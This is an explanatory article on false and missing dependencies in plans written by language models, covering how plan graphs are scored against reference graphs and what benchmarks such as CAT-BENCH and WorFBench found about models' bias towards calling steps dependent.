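# Hallucination and bias in plans written by language models: where false dependencies come from and how to check for them

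## Plans, dependencies and the kinds of error

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. People now use these models to write plans as well as answer questions. A plan might cover how to fix a bug, how to move patients between hospital beds, or which tool a software agent should call first. The plans usually read well, but many contain claims with no basis in the task. A plan may require one step to wait for another that is unrelated to it, include a tool or an object that does not exist, or apply a familiar rule where the task has a different one. Researchers call most of these errors *hallucination*, and use the term *bias* when a model repeatedly errs in the same direction.

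"Hallucination" and "bias" don't mean much when applied to a plan unless we can say what makes a plan correct. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence much older than language models, provides a definition.

### Steps, preconditions and effects

A plan is a set of steps meant to reach a goal, with any constraints on their order. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are what it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every step is possible when its turn comes and the final situation satisfies the goal. This is the field's usual criterion, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*.

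The standard test problem is Blocksworld, in which a single arm moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. Suppose block A sits on block B, B and C stand on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. Picking up B has three preconditions: B is on the table, nothing is on top of B, and the arm is empty. Because A is on top of B, picking up B depends on unstacking A. Unstacking A leaves the arm full, so the arm has to put A down before it can pick up B. The whole plan is to unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack B on C, with each step depending on the one before it.

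A dependency is a claim that one step must finish before another can start. Diagrams show it as an arrow, or *edge*, from one step to the other. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) give three reasons a dependency can be real. The most common is that one step produces a fact that the other needs, as with A and B. The second is that one step needs a fact that the other destroys. For example, an arm that has to move C and set D on top of it must pick up C first, because C is no longer clear once D is on it. The third reason involves three steps. Sanding a floor covers it in dust, so it must come before sweeping, which leaves the floor clean for varnishing. If no such link connects two steps, directly or through other steps, they can go in either order.

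To check any of this, a computer needs the rules in a formal notation, usually PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. One part of a PDDL description lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The three preconditions for picking up a block are written `(and (clear ?ob) (on-table ?ob) (arm-empty))`, where `?ob` stands for any block. A program called a validator simulates a plan against these rules and reports the first step that breaks one.

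### Order on the page and order in the task

A written plan lists its steps in some order, even when the task doesn't require one. In *PIP-LLM* (2025), a system for coordinating teams of robots, the planner lists "open fridge 1" and then "open fridge 2". Opening the first fridge changes nothing that the second action needs, so two robots can do both at once. A plan that allows for this has a *partial order*, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps and lets the others run in either order or at the same time.

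*Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 2011) gives a larger example from a toy-car factory. Fitting the wheels takes five steps: move the wheels to the workstation, pressurise an air container, inflate the tyres, move the chassis to the workstation, and mount the wheels. Treating that list as a strict sequence fixes the order of all ten pairs of steps, but the task needs only four direct orderings. Moving the wheels and pressurising the container must both come before inflating the tyres. Inflating the tyres and moving the chassis must both come before mounting the wheels. Two more orderings follow from these. For instance, pressurising must come before mounting because it must come before inflation, which must come before mounting. All six together are the plan's *transitive closure*, meaning every ordering it implies, including those that run through intermediate steps.

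Four of the ten pairs are therefore free. Islam and colleagues measure this freedom with *flex*, which is one minus the share of pairs that the plan orders. The binding list scores 0, and the plan with only the necessary arrows scores 1 − 6/10, or 0.4.

### The kinds of error

The examples below use the Blocksworld task from above, in which block A starts on block B, block C is beside them, and the goal is to put B on C. They also add a separate job, which is to put block E on block F.

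| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented object or step | The plan stacks B on block G. There is no block G. |
| Extra dependency | "E can go on F only once B is on C." Either job can come first. |
| Missing dependency | The plan allows the arm to reach for B before A is off it. |
| Extra precondition | "A block can only go on a block that stands on the table." The lower block need only be clear. |
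| Missing precondition | "The arm can pick up any clear block on the table." It must also be empty. |
| Unstated constraint | "A must end up back on top of B." The goal contains no such condition. |

Papers also call an extra dependency *spurious* or *hallucinated*. It affects only one pair of steps, but a wrong precondition applies every time the action occurs, so a single one can add false arrows throughout a plan. A wrong precondition can also make a solvable task look impossible. For example, the extra precondition in the table, applied literally, rules out any tower of three blocks.

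Inventions are the easiest errors to picture. *HEAL* (2025), a study of models that plan for household robots, describes a task that involved arranging chairs. A chair in the simulated home could be clean, free, grabbed or occupied, but the model gave it the state "ARRANGED", which fits the wording of the request but does not exist in the simulation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of agent errors, includes clicks on buttons that are not there. It also includes actions based on wishes that go beyond what the user asked for, which belong in the table's last row.

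Precondition errors are less obvious and were, at least in older models, more common. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models of that year on household tasks in two simulators. It reported rates of 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for unnecessary additional steps, and traced many of these errors to overlooked preconditions. For example, a plan would have a seated person walk across the room without first standing up, or take something out of a closed container. Those models are now outdated, but the distinctions between these errors are still useful.

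### Hallucination and bias

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, define hallucination for systems that work in steps. Every entity, value and claim the model generates should appear in, or follow from, the evidence gathered so far, the task specification and the system's role in the job. Content that fails on any of these counts is a hallucination. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) adds that flawed plans seem plausible, and it names poor modelling of dependencies as a frequent reason models break a goal into the wrong parts.

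Bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction, and a single plan cannot establish it. For example, two models might each judge 200 pairs of steps, half of which are dependent, and each get 40 pairs wrong. The first model makes 20 errors in each direction, while the second calls independent steps dependent in 38 of its 40 errors. The models are equally accurate, but only the second is biased towards "dependent". Each of its 38 false dependencies is also a hallucination, so the terms overlap, although "hallucination" describes an item of content and "bias" describes a pattern across many answers.

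Li and colleagues found biases of this sort in how models described actions. The models tended to list too few facts about the state of objects among an action's preconditions and too many among its effects. They did the reverse with spatial relations. The researchers also describe a "reporting bias" that comes from human writing. People write "put the chicken on the table" and leave out the plate. When asked for the goal of serving a meal, every model they tested put the chicken directly on the table.

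### Why extra dependencies stay hidden

Omitting a real dependency and adding a false one have very different consequences. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, illustrates both with a ten-step job in which an agent has to fix a login bug. The agent searches two parts of a program, reads a file from each, analyses the cause, and then patches, tests and documents. If the planner omits the dependency between reading the login file and the analysis, the analysis can start before the file has been read, and it then fails for lack of input. If the planner instead adds a false dependency that makes the second search wait for the first, every step still succeeds, but the job takes longer. Wei's proposed system would catch the omission when a step's output fell short of its specification, but it has no way to catch the false dependency, because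 the plan is well formed and no step fails.

How much time false arrows add to a plan depends on the task. Bäckström's complete car assembly takes 29 time units with its nine steps in sequence, and 25 after he removes every ordering that can be dropped. He saves more time by reversing the order of two steps. The top and the wheels cannot go on at the same time, so one must go first, but it need not be the wheels. An arrow can therefore be false even between two steps that can never overlap. In language-model agents, *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) attributes its lower number of execution steps on three benchmarks to running independent branches in parallel, which a false arrow between them would prevent. False arrows also make a plan harder to revise, because when a step fails or changes, everything that supposedly depends on it has to wait or be reviewed.

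A success rate does not measure any of this, and running the plan through a validator does not help much either. Both fridges end up open whether or not the plan claims that one had to wait for the other, and the sequence breaks no rule. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues checked every action in the plans of four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each). When the models had to write a whole plan in advance, 89% of the failures were plans with an impossible action. This is good evidence about broken preconditions but not about extra dependencies, because the models had to answer with one action per line, a format with no place to state dependencies.

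The contrast has exceptions in both directions. Under Bäckström's definition, a partially ordered plan is valid only if every sequence it permits is valid, so a missing dependency makes the plan wrong from the start. But a system that runs the steps one at a time in the listed order may never hit a bad sequence, and the error may appear only when someone runs steps in parallel. Extra dependencies can also do harm. Bäckström points out that when there are deadlines, an over-constrained plan may have no workable schedule even though a looser version does. A false dependency that runs in the opposite direction to a real one creates a loop in which each step waits for the other.

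### Prior knowledge and external constraints

A model can draw a dependency from the prompt or from prior knowledge, meaning what it absorbed in training, which papers also call *parametric* knowledge. *CARL* (2026), a training method for planning, uses a Blocksworld prompt that states the rules in plain English, including that the hand must be empty before it takes a block. But Blocksworld has been in textbooks for decades, so a model could produce a correct plan without using the rules in the prompt. A reader can tell which source the model used only when the two disagree, for example if the prompt describes a hand that can hold two blocks and the model still plans for a hand that holds one.

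A planner needs prior knowledge because prompts often leave out obvious requirements. People who ask for milk from the fridge rarely add that the door has to be open, and a planner that doesn't know this will fail. A dependency should therefore be judged by whether the task requires it, not by whether the prompt mentions it.

Checking a plan's dependencies requires an *external constraint*, a rule about the task that is available independently of the planning model. The easiest kind to use is a tool's signature, the list of inputs it accepts and outputs it returns. If a plan feeds the output of one tool into another that cannot accept it, that dependency is wrong. *GNNVerifier* (2026), a checker for plans made of tool calls, counts such mismatches separately from dependencies where the types fit but the connection goes against the user's request. A signature can therefore show that a dependency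 is wrong, but not that the task needs it.

Written procedures add further dependencies. Badave and colleagues had reviewers examine 225 records of agents working on industrial maintenance questions. Procedural errors, in which an agent skips, reorders or makes up a required step, accounted for 38.5% of the hallucinations identified. The researchers note that nobody can spot such an error without knowing the prescribed workflow. Some of these rules come from policy rather than physics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that authentication must precede data access. The data may be readable without authentication.

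Formal rules, such as a PDDL description, are the most exact if they are correct. If a language model drafts them, they may share its mistakes. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from ordinary language into PDDL kept the intended meaning.

Finally, a plan can be checked by carrying it out, either in the world or in a simulation. In one of the test environments that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built, an attempt to switch off a server that still carries traffic fails immediately, regardless of the assumptions in the plan. Execution gives strong evidence, but it tests only the steps that someone tries, in the order in which they try them.

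It is easier to prove that a plan is missing a dependency than to prove that it has an unnecessary one. A single rule that requires the dependency is enough to show that it is missing. To show that a dependency is unnecessary, a checker must establish that nothing requires it, which takes the complete preconditions and effects of the steps involved and any policy that applies to them. Alternatively, the checker can carry out the later step without the earlier one and see whether it works.

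## Writing a plan as a graph and scoring its dependencies

Complete rules for a task are often unavailable, so researchers usually check a plan's dependencies against a *reference graph*, which records the dependencies that a person, or sometimes another program, has judged the task to have. Each step in the graph is a *node*, and each dependency is an *edge* between two nodes. The plan's score depends on which edges the checker counts and on how good the reference graph is.

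### Moving a service to a new server

Suppose a company wants to move its booking service to a new server and asks a model for a plan.

| Step | Minutes | Really has to wait for | Waits for, in the model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Back up the data | 30 | nothing | nothing |
| B. Set up the server | 20 | nothing | A |
| C. Install the software | 15 | B | B |
| D. Restore the data | 25 | A and B | A and C |
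| E. Test | 10 | C and D | C and D |

The true graph has five edges: B→C, A→D, B→D, C→E and D→E. The model's graph has six: A→B, B→C, C→D, A→D, C→E and D→E. It has two extra dependencies, A→B and C→D, and is missing B→D.

The model's plan still works every time, because its edges allow only the order A, B, C, D, E, which respects all five real dependencies. But it is slower than the true plan if the company has enough staff to do any number of steps at once. In the true plan, the backup and server steps start together, the software is installed from minute 20 to minute 35, the restore runs from minute 30 to minute 55, and testing ends at minute 65. The model's plan takes 100 minutes because it allows only one step at a time.

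### From a list of steps to a graph

Models often return a numbered list, so someone has to decide which arrows to draw. *TaskLAMA* (Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of doing this for everyday projects such as planning a wedding. The simplest is to make each step depend on the one before it. For the service move, this gives A→B→C→D→E, which allows the same single order as the model's six edges.

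Another way is to ask the model, for each pair of steps, whether the first must come before the second. The researchers tried this on steps that people had written, so that bad steps could not affect the result. The model was right 47.5% of the time with a few examples in the prompt, and 49.6% when the examples also gave reasons. Always answering "no dependency" would have scored 53.8%. The untuned model could score below that only because more than half of the dependencies it predicted were false. Tuning on labelled examples raised accuracy to 78.6%.

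Answers about separate pairs of steps can also form a loop, with A before B, B before C, and C before A. Yuan and colleagues dropped the dependencies in a loop and left those steps with no set order among them.

Their last method swaps random pairs of steps in the original list, has the model score each new sequence, and keeps the best ones. If two steps appear in both orders among the sequences kept, the graph has no arrow between them. For example, if B, A, C, D, E scored about as well as A, B, C, D, E, the backup and the server set-up would count as independent.

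None of these methods clearly beat the plain list when the model had also written the steps. The list scored 18.3, the tuned model 18.0 and the swapping method 18.4 on a measure of how well each step's immediate predecessors matched the reference. All three scores are so low partly because the measure compares wording.

Later benchmarks usually ask the model for the edges directly. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) has the model number its steps and list the edges as pairs of numbers. When steps pass data to each other, a program can also work out edges from the data. If the restore step (D) takes the file that the backup step (A) produced, then D depends on A. *TraceCompiler* (2026) built its reference edges from such links, hid which step had produced each value, and had an automated method recover the edges. The method found 248 of 250 dependencies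 in 48 dialogues, which is a small sample. Data links also do not reveal every dependency. For example, restoring the data needs a working server, even if no file passes from step B to step D.

### Scoring the direct edges

The standard measures are edge precision, recall and F1, which Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*, define as follows:

- Precision = edges in both graphs ÷ edges in the model's graph
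- Recall = edges in both graphs ÷ edges in the reference graph
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The two graphs for the service move share four edges: B→C, A→D, C→E and D→E. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.73. Extra dependencies lower precision and missing ones lower recall, so readers can't tell from F1 alone which kind of error is more common.

Recall alone is worse, because extra dependencies cannot reduce it. *DiG-Plan* (2026), a system for planning tool calls, uses recall as its edge measure. On the service move, a planner that drew an arrow from every step to every later step would get a recall of 5/5, even though three of its ten arrows would be false.

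### Scoring everything the plan implies

A checker can compare transitive closures instead. The true graph's closure has seven orderings, which are the five direct edges plus A→E and B→E. The closure of the model's graph has ten, one for every pair. Precision is 7/10, recall is 7/7 and F1 rises to 0.82.

The two scores differ on B→D. The model drew no arrow from B to D, so the direct score counts that dependency as missing. But the model did draw B→C and C→D, which together make D wait for B, so the closure score counts it as present. The model correctly puts the restore after the server, but only because it wrongly makes the restore wait for software that it doesn't need.

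Closures are better for predicting what will happen when someone runs the plan as written. If the steps are right, a recall of 1 means that every run the plan permits follows the required orders, and low precision means that the plan rules out orders that would have worked. Direct edges are better when someone will explain or change the plan. In this example, anyone who deleted the false edge C→D would also have to add B→D.

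Comparing closures also counts some errors more than once. The false arrow A→B, followed by the real arrow B→C, means that the software must wait for the backup, so two false arrows produce three false orderings. Direct scoring, by contrast, penalises redundant arrows. If the model had added B→E, its precision would have fallen, even though testing already comes after the server set-up.

Researchers who extract timelines from text usually avoid the second problem with a measure called *temporal awareness*. *A Survey on Temporal Reasoning for Temporal Information Extraction from Text* (2020) notes that different sets of relations can describe the same timeline, and *A Structured Learning Approach to Temporal Relation Extraction* (2019) gives the formula for the measure. The checker first strips each graph of edges that follow from others. Precision is the share of the model's remaining edges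 that appear in the reference's closure, and recall is the share of the reference's remaining edges that appear in the model's closure. Stripping reduces the model's plan to A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and only two of these edges are right.

| What the checker compares | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edges | 4/6 | 4/5 | 0.73 |
| Transitive closures | 7/10 | 7/7 | 0.82 |
| Temporal awareness | 2/4 | 5/5 | 0.67 |

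One plan therefore has three F1 scores, and figures from two studies are comparable only if both counted edges in the same way.

None of the three scores measures delay. Adding A→B to the true graph would lengthen the move from 65 minutes to 85, while adding C→D instead would lengthen it to only 70, yet direct-edge precision would be 5/6 in both cases. If time matters, the checker should also compute the *critical path*, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest.

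### Tools and links that do not exist

Some planners must choose from a fixed set of tools. In *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave models a graph of the available tools, with a link wherever one tool could follow another, for example because the first tool's output matched the second's input format. They then measured the *node hallucination ratio*, which is how often a model names a tool that is not in the graph, and the *edge hallucination ratio*, which is how often it gives a dependency that is not in the graph.

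An extra dependency counts as an edge hallucination only if the tool graph doesn't allow that link. If the graph allowed a link from installing software to restoring data, the model's C→D would be an extra dependency but not an edge hallucination. In one of the datasets, which covers everyday services, the graph has 40 tools and 1,560 links, which is every possible ordered pair. Only an arrow to or from an invented tool could therefore count as an edge hallucination there.

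Wu and colleagues found that models with higher hallucination ratios planned worse. They chart the ratios for a 23-tool graph and a 260-tool graph, and the larger graph has the higher ratio. Their edge F1 scores, in per cent and with one worked example in the prompt, show a less regular pattern:

| Model | 23 tools | 260 tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 45.7 | 30.9 |
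| CodeLlama-13B | 28.9 | 30.4 |

The two sets differ in age as well as size. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo had probably seen material related to the smaller, older set in training. As a remedy, they tried letting a graph neural network (a program that works directly on nodes and links) choose each tool from those linked to the previous one. This raised the share of GPT-4-turbo plans with exactly the right tools from 28.2% to 37.2% on the large graph, but only from 33.7% to 34.1% on the small one. They attribute part of the models' difficulty to training on sequences, which can teach false associations.

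*GraphArena* (2024) isolates the effect of size better, although its problems are not plans. In one task, GPT-4o had to find the greatest distance between any two nodes in a graph, and its hallucination rate rose from 16% with 5 nodes to more than 80% with 30.

These results come from older models, but newer ones also invent edges. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on graph-colouring puzzles. Every model whose reasoning the researchers could read sometimes described an edge that was not in the puzzle.

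### WorFBench and the gap between sequences and graphs

Tool names can be matched exactly, but two descriptions of the same step may use different words. WorFBench, Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, therefore uses a language model to measure how similar two descriptions are. It pairs each step in the plan with at most one step in the reference, then computes two scores.

The *chain score* uses only the order in which the model lists its steps. It finds the longest series of steps that agrees with some order the reference allows. The *graph score* uses the arrows. It applies subgraph matching to find the largest group of steps that have exactly the same arrows between them in both graphs. For each score, the benchmark divides the size of the match by the number of steps in the model's plan to get precision, and by the number in the reference to get recall.

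On the service move, the model's list is in a valid order, so its chain score is 5/5. The two graphs disagree about three pairs: A and B, B and D, and C and D. The largest group of steps that contains none of these pairs has three steps, such as A, D and E, so the graph score is 3/5. This calculation leaves out the start and end markers that WorFBench adds. Because the score counts steps and not arrows, it cannot show bias. Adding A→B to the true graph would give a score of 4/5, and so would removing B→D.

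Qiao and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,146 tasks, ranging from tool calls to household chores. GPT-4 averaged 67.3% for chains and 52.5% for graphs, a gap of about 15 points. The gap was almost the same for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (66.7% and 51.6%), and was 20 points for GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a plan with its steps in perfect order can still lose points for its edges. The models also had trouble with the edges themselves. When the researchers supplied the correct steps and asked only for the edges, the graph scores improved but were still unsatisfactory.

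Matching descriptions also adds noise to the score. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) altered 4,973 WorFBench references by known amounts. Rewording a tenth of the steps, with every arrow left in place, lowered the graph score in 20% of cases, and rewording half lowered it in 59%. The study required a closer match between descriptions than WorFBench does, so the effect in WorFBench may be smaller. It did not test wrong dependencies, so it does not establish how reliably the score detects them.

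### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wei and colleagues measured edges directly, on a benchmark of plans that combine tools from a library of 4,535. The last row of the table shows results for a small model they trained for the task.

| Model | Easy: node F1 | Easy: edge F1 | Hard: node F1 | Hard: edge F1 | Hard: whole graph correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 10% |
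| Claude 3.7 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 32% |

On the hard tasks, the general models chose most of the right tools but got about half of the dependencies wrong. A wrong tool makes its dependencies wrong too, but this explains only part of the drop. If GPT-4o's tool errors fell at random, roughly 0.86 × 0.86, or 74%, of its dependencies would still join two correct tools. Its edge precision was 0.45 and its recall 0.48, so it had similar numbers of extra and missing dependencies.

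Models are much better at judging whether one tool's output can serve as another's input than at judging whether a particular request needs that connection. In *Bridging Tool Dependencies and Domain Knowledge* (2025), GPT-4o identified possible connections from the tools' documentation with 90.7% precision and 80.5% recall.

These models are old, and their scores should not be used to judge current models. The measures have changed less. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (October 2026) still reports node F1 and edge F1.

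### Where reference graphs come from

People drew the reference graphs for *TaskLAMA*, which cover 1,612 tasks, and needed three rounds of training to do it. Their early mistakes included drawing a plain sequence where the task needed a graph, the same error the benchmark is meant to detect in models.

Other references come from records of what a program did. Wu and colleagues built some of theirs from lists of tool calls by drawing an arrow from each call to the next. In all five of their datasets, the average reference has exactly one fewer arrow than steps, as a chain does. Scoring against a chain can favor plans with extra dependencies. If the reference for the service move were A→B→C→D→E, the model's plan would get a direct-edge F1 of 0.80 and the true graph only 0.44.

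Language models write many of the rest. GPT-4 drew the WorFBench graphs, and the researchers discarded about 30% of them because sorting the steps by their arrows did not reproduce the original list. That filter discards graphs with arrows that point backwards but cannot detect a false arrow that points forwards, so the model's six edges for the service move would pass. People then checked the test set by hand. *OrchBench* (2026) requires a generated graph of n tasks to have at least n − 1 edges, which would reject a correct graph of two unrelated jobs.

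DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references for Wei and colleagues' benchmark but scored only 0.41 against them on the hard tasks. Some of the mismatches may be planning errors, and others may be errors in the references or equally good alternatives. The gap between a model's score and 1 is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the model is wrong.

Declared workflows are not always reliable references either. *GRADE* (2026) found loops in 74 of the 1,051 workflow graphs in one collection. It also notes that an arrow in such a graph does not show that the later step used the earlier one's result.

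### When several references are correct

If the alternatives differ only in order, a single graph can cover them all. *When Tools Fail* (2026) lists every order that its task graph allows, so a planner isn't penalized for choosing an unusual one. For workflows with branches, *MCPGen* (2026) scores an order by how many of the reference's dependencies it satisfies. Both approaches can fairly score a planner that returns only a sequence, but neither can detect extra dependencies.

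The correct dependencies sometimes vary with the situation. The arrow C→D is false for the service move as described, but some software has to create an empty database before anyone can load data into it. For that software, C→D is real, and the direct-edge F1 of the model's unchanged plan rises from 0.73 to 0.83. A reference should therefore state its assumptions. Yuan and colleagues had their annotators write down their assumptions before listing any steps, so "plan a wedding" became "plan a wedding in Italy".

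The same task can also have two valid graphs. In Bäckström's car factory, the top and the wheels can go on in either order but not at the same time, so one correct graph has an arrow from the top to the wheels and another has the reverse. Merging them would create a loop, and keeping only the arrows they share would let both jobs run at once. The checker has to keep the two graphs separate, score the plan against each, and use the better score.

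## When the order of steps is read as a dependency

In the model's plan for the server move, the server setup depends on the backup, but only because the backup comes first in the list. Neither job needs anything from the other. Many extra dependencies may arise this way, when a model marks step 7 as dependent on step 3 because step 3 is listed earlier.

List order carries some information, since writers tend to put a step that others need near the top, but a single list is weak evidence. *TaPeR* (2026), a method for working out the required order of a task from demonstrations, has a formula for the strength of such evidence. If one demonstration puts the backup before the server set-up, the probability that this is the usual order is 0.75. With five demonstrations that agree, the probability is 0.98, and with two demonstrations, one in each order, it is 0.5. Even if the backup usually comes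 first, that may be a habit rather than a sign that the server set-up depends on it.

### Asking about pairs of steps

*CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell order from dependency, using yes/no questions about 57 cooking recipes. Annotators had already drawn a dependency graph for each recipe, and the questions cover both direct and indirect dependencies. In a shortcake recipe, for example, putting the dough on a tray must happen before moving the cakes to a rack to cool, because the baking comes in between.

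Each pair appears in two forms with the same correct answer, such as "Must step 8 happen before step 10?" and "Must step 10 happen after step 8?" Half of the 2,840 questions concern dependent steps and half concern independent ones. The researchers discarded some independent pairs to get this balance, so "yes" would have been a poor guess for the original recipes too.

GPT-4o, answering without an explanation, got 92% of the dependent questions right but only 19% of the independent ones. It answered yes to more than 85% of all questions, and its overall accuracy was about 55%, where a coin toss would get 50%. Most of the nine models leaned the same way:

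| Model, answer only | Dependent: correct | Independent: correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 23% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 39% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 37% | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 46% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 69% | 0.59 |

F1 here is the average of two scores, one for each kind of question, and random answers would score about 0.5. The bias toward seeing a dependency was strongest for steps far apart in the recipe, where models usually recognised only about 20% of the independent pairs.

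Lal and colleagues suggest that the models use list order as a shortcut. Their data fit this idea but don't prove it, because the questions follow the order of the list and a model biased towards answering "yes" would produce the same pattern. *Unveiling Divergent Inductive Biases of LLMs on Temporal Data* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that a bias towards "yes" is the explanation. On true-or-false questions about the order of events, GPT-4 leaned towards "false" and GPT-3.5 towards "true". When they had to name the relation, GPT-4 leaned towards "before" and GPT-3.5 towards "after". A model's bias can therefore depend on the wording of the question.

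### Explaining, reasoning, voting and examples

The researchers tried several ways to improve GPT-4o's answers.

| Method | Dependent: correct | Independent: correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 92% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Majority of three answers | not reported | not reported | 0.49 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 98% | about 32% | 0.60 |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | not reported | not reported | 0.68 |
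| Answer, then explanation | 86% | 57% | 0.70 |

The 32% is not a published figure, but it follows from the precision and recall that Lal and colleagues report for the dependent questions.

Asking for an explanation after the answer helped most. Seven of the nine models improved with explanations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the highest score, 0.73. This is odd because a model writes its words in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have informed it. The improvement more likely came from the request itself. The examples in the paper tell the model to "explain why or why not" one step must follow another, which may make it more likely to answer "no".

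Reasoning before answering is the more common technique, but it helped less. The researchers conclude that it increased GPT-4o's bias towards dependence. False dependencies did rise as a share of its errors, from 91% with the answer alone to about 97%, but their number fell because the model made fewer errors overall.

Majority voting made no difference. It can remove errors that vary between attempts, but not a bias that all the attempts share. Adding worked examples to the prompt did help. For each question, the researchers used a keyword search to find the five most similar questions in a separate set, and included them with their answers.

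A good explanation doesn't mean the answer is correct. Crowd workers rated GPT-4o's explanations 3.84 out of 5 on average. The average fell to 2.93 when the researchers gave every explanation of a wrong answer a zero, which means many of the wrong answers had convincing explanations.

The best result was o1-preview's 0.80, though it still did somewhat better on dependent questions (0.83) than on independent ones (0.76). All these scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, not current ones.

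### Missed chains

GPT-4o also misses real dependencies, although the overall scores suggest the opposite error, an excess of "yes" answers. Lal and colleagues examined 50 of the model's wrong answers and found that 40% were failures to follow a chain of dependencies. In one example, the model stated that cooling the shortcakes did not depend on mixing the flour, but the cook has to make the dough before baking the cakes and bake them before cooling them. In another 38% of the errors, the model overlooked an effect or a precondition, and the published examples of these are also missed dependencies.

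The sample is hard to reconcile with the full results. When GPT-4o explained its answers, it got 43% of the independent questions wrong and 14% of the dependent ones, so false dependencies outnumbered missed ones by about three to one. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of missed chains among all errors. The sample does show that a model can infer too many dependencies and still miss real ones.

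### Swapping independent steps

If two steps are independent, their order in the list should not affect the answer. Lal and colleagues swapped the two steps in each independent pair and asked the same question again. GPT-4o gave the same answer only 48% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50%. Llama 3 8B was the most stable, at 84%, although it was one of the least accurate models.

Much of Llama's stability probably comes from its tendency to assume that later steps depend on earlier ones. It had wrongly said yes to 77% of the questions about independent steps. When the researchers swapped two steps, they kept the step numbers in the question, so "Must step 12 happen after step 7?" still asked whether the later step needed the earlier one. A model that always assumed so would answer yes both times and get a perfect score for consistency.

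GPT-4o's changes are more informative because they show that the content of the steps affected its answers, not just the order in which they were listed. It had said yes to 81% of the original questions, so at most 19% of its answers could have changed from no to yes. Since 52% changed in total, at least 33% must have changed from yes to no. In those cases, it accepted that the second step needed the first, but not that the first needed the second.

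Some of the labels may also be wrong. The paper illustrates the swap with two steps from the shortcake recipe, "beat cream until it begins to thicken" and "add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form". It labels them independent because the sugar supposedly goes into the dough. But cooks beat cream, not dough, to stiff peaks, so the sugar almost certainly has to follow the cream. A "yes" after the swap would therefore have been correct but marked wrong. One doubtful label doesn't undermine a gap as large as 92% against 19%, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

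A second test compared the answers to the "before" and "after" forms of each question. GPT-4o's answers agreed for 80% of pairs, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's for only 46%. High agreement can mislead here too, because random answers with the same share of yeses as GPT-4o's would agree about 77% of the time, and a model that always answered yes would reach 100%.

### Later models

*ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025) uses a version of the task in which one step is a picture. The model sees a frame from an instructional video and has to decide whether the step it shows must come before, or after, a short passage of the written plan. About half of the 764 examples are dependent.

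OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, got about 61% of the dependent examples and of the independent ones right, so it favored neither answer but was still often wrong. The smaller o4-mini got 73% of the dependent examples and 46% of the independent ones right. People scored 0.98 on a sample of the questions, against 0.62 for o3. The bias toward answering "dependent" was not universal among older models either, since Llama 3.2 called almost every example independent when it answered directly.

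Pictures make the task harder, but they explain only part of the gap. The researchers attributed 62 of 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and o3 to failing to recognise a precondition or an effect. In the rest, the models misread the picture, or misidentified the step or how far it had progressed.

In the more recent *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026), models had to state how every pair of events in a story related in time, once for A relative to B and once for B relative to A. The two answers contradicted each other for between 0.3% and 37.6% of pairs, depending on the model. Most of the models tested were fast, low-cost versions of current models, including GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

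The models did worst on flashbacks, where both the story and the list of events in the prompt give the later event first. They may rely on the order of telling, but this result doesn't establish that. How consistent a model was also revealed little about how accurate it was. A story's timeline differs from a plan's dependency graph, so these results show only that contradictions between the two directions persist in some current models.

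### How training can produce the habit

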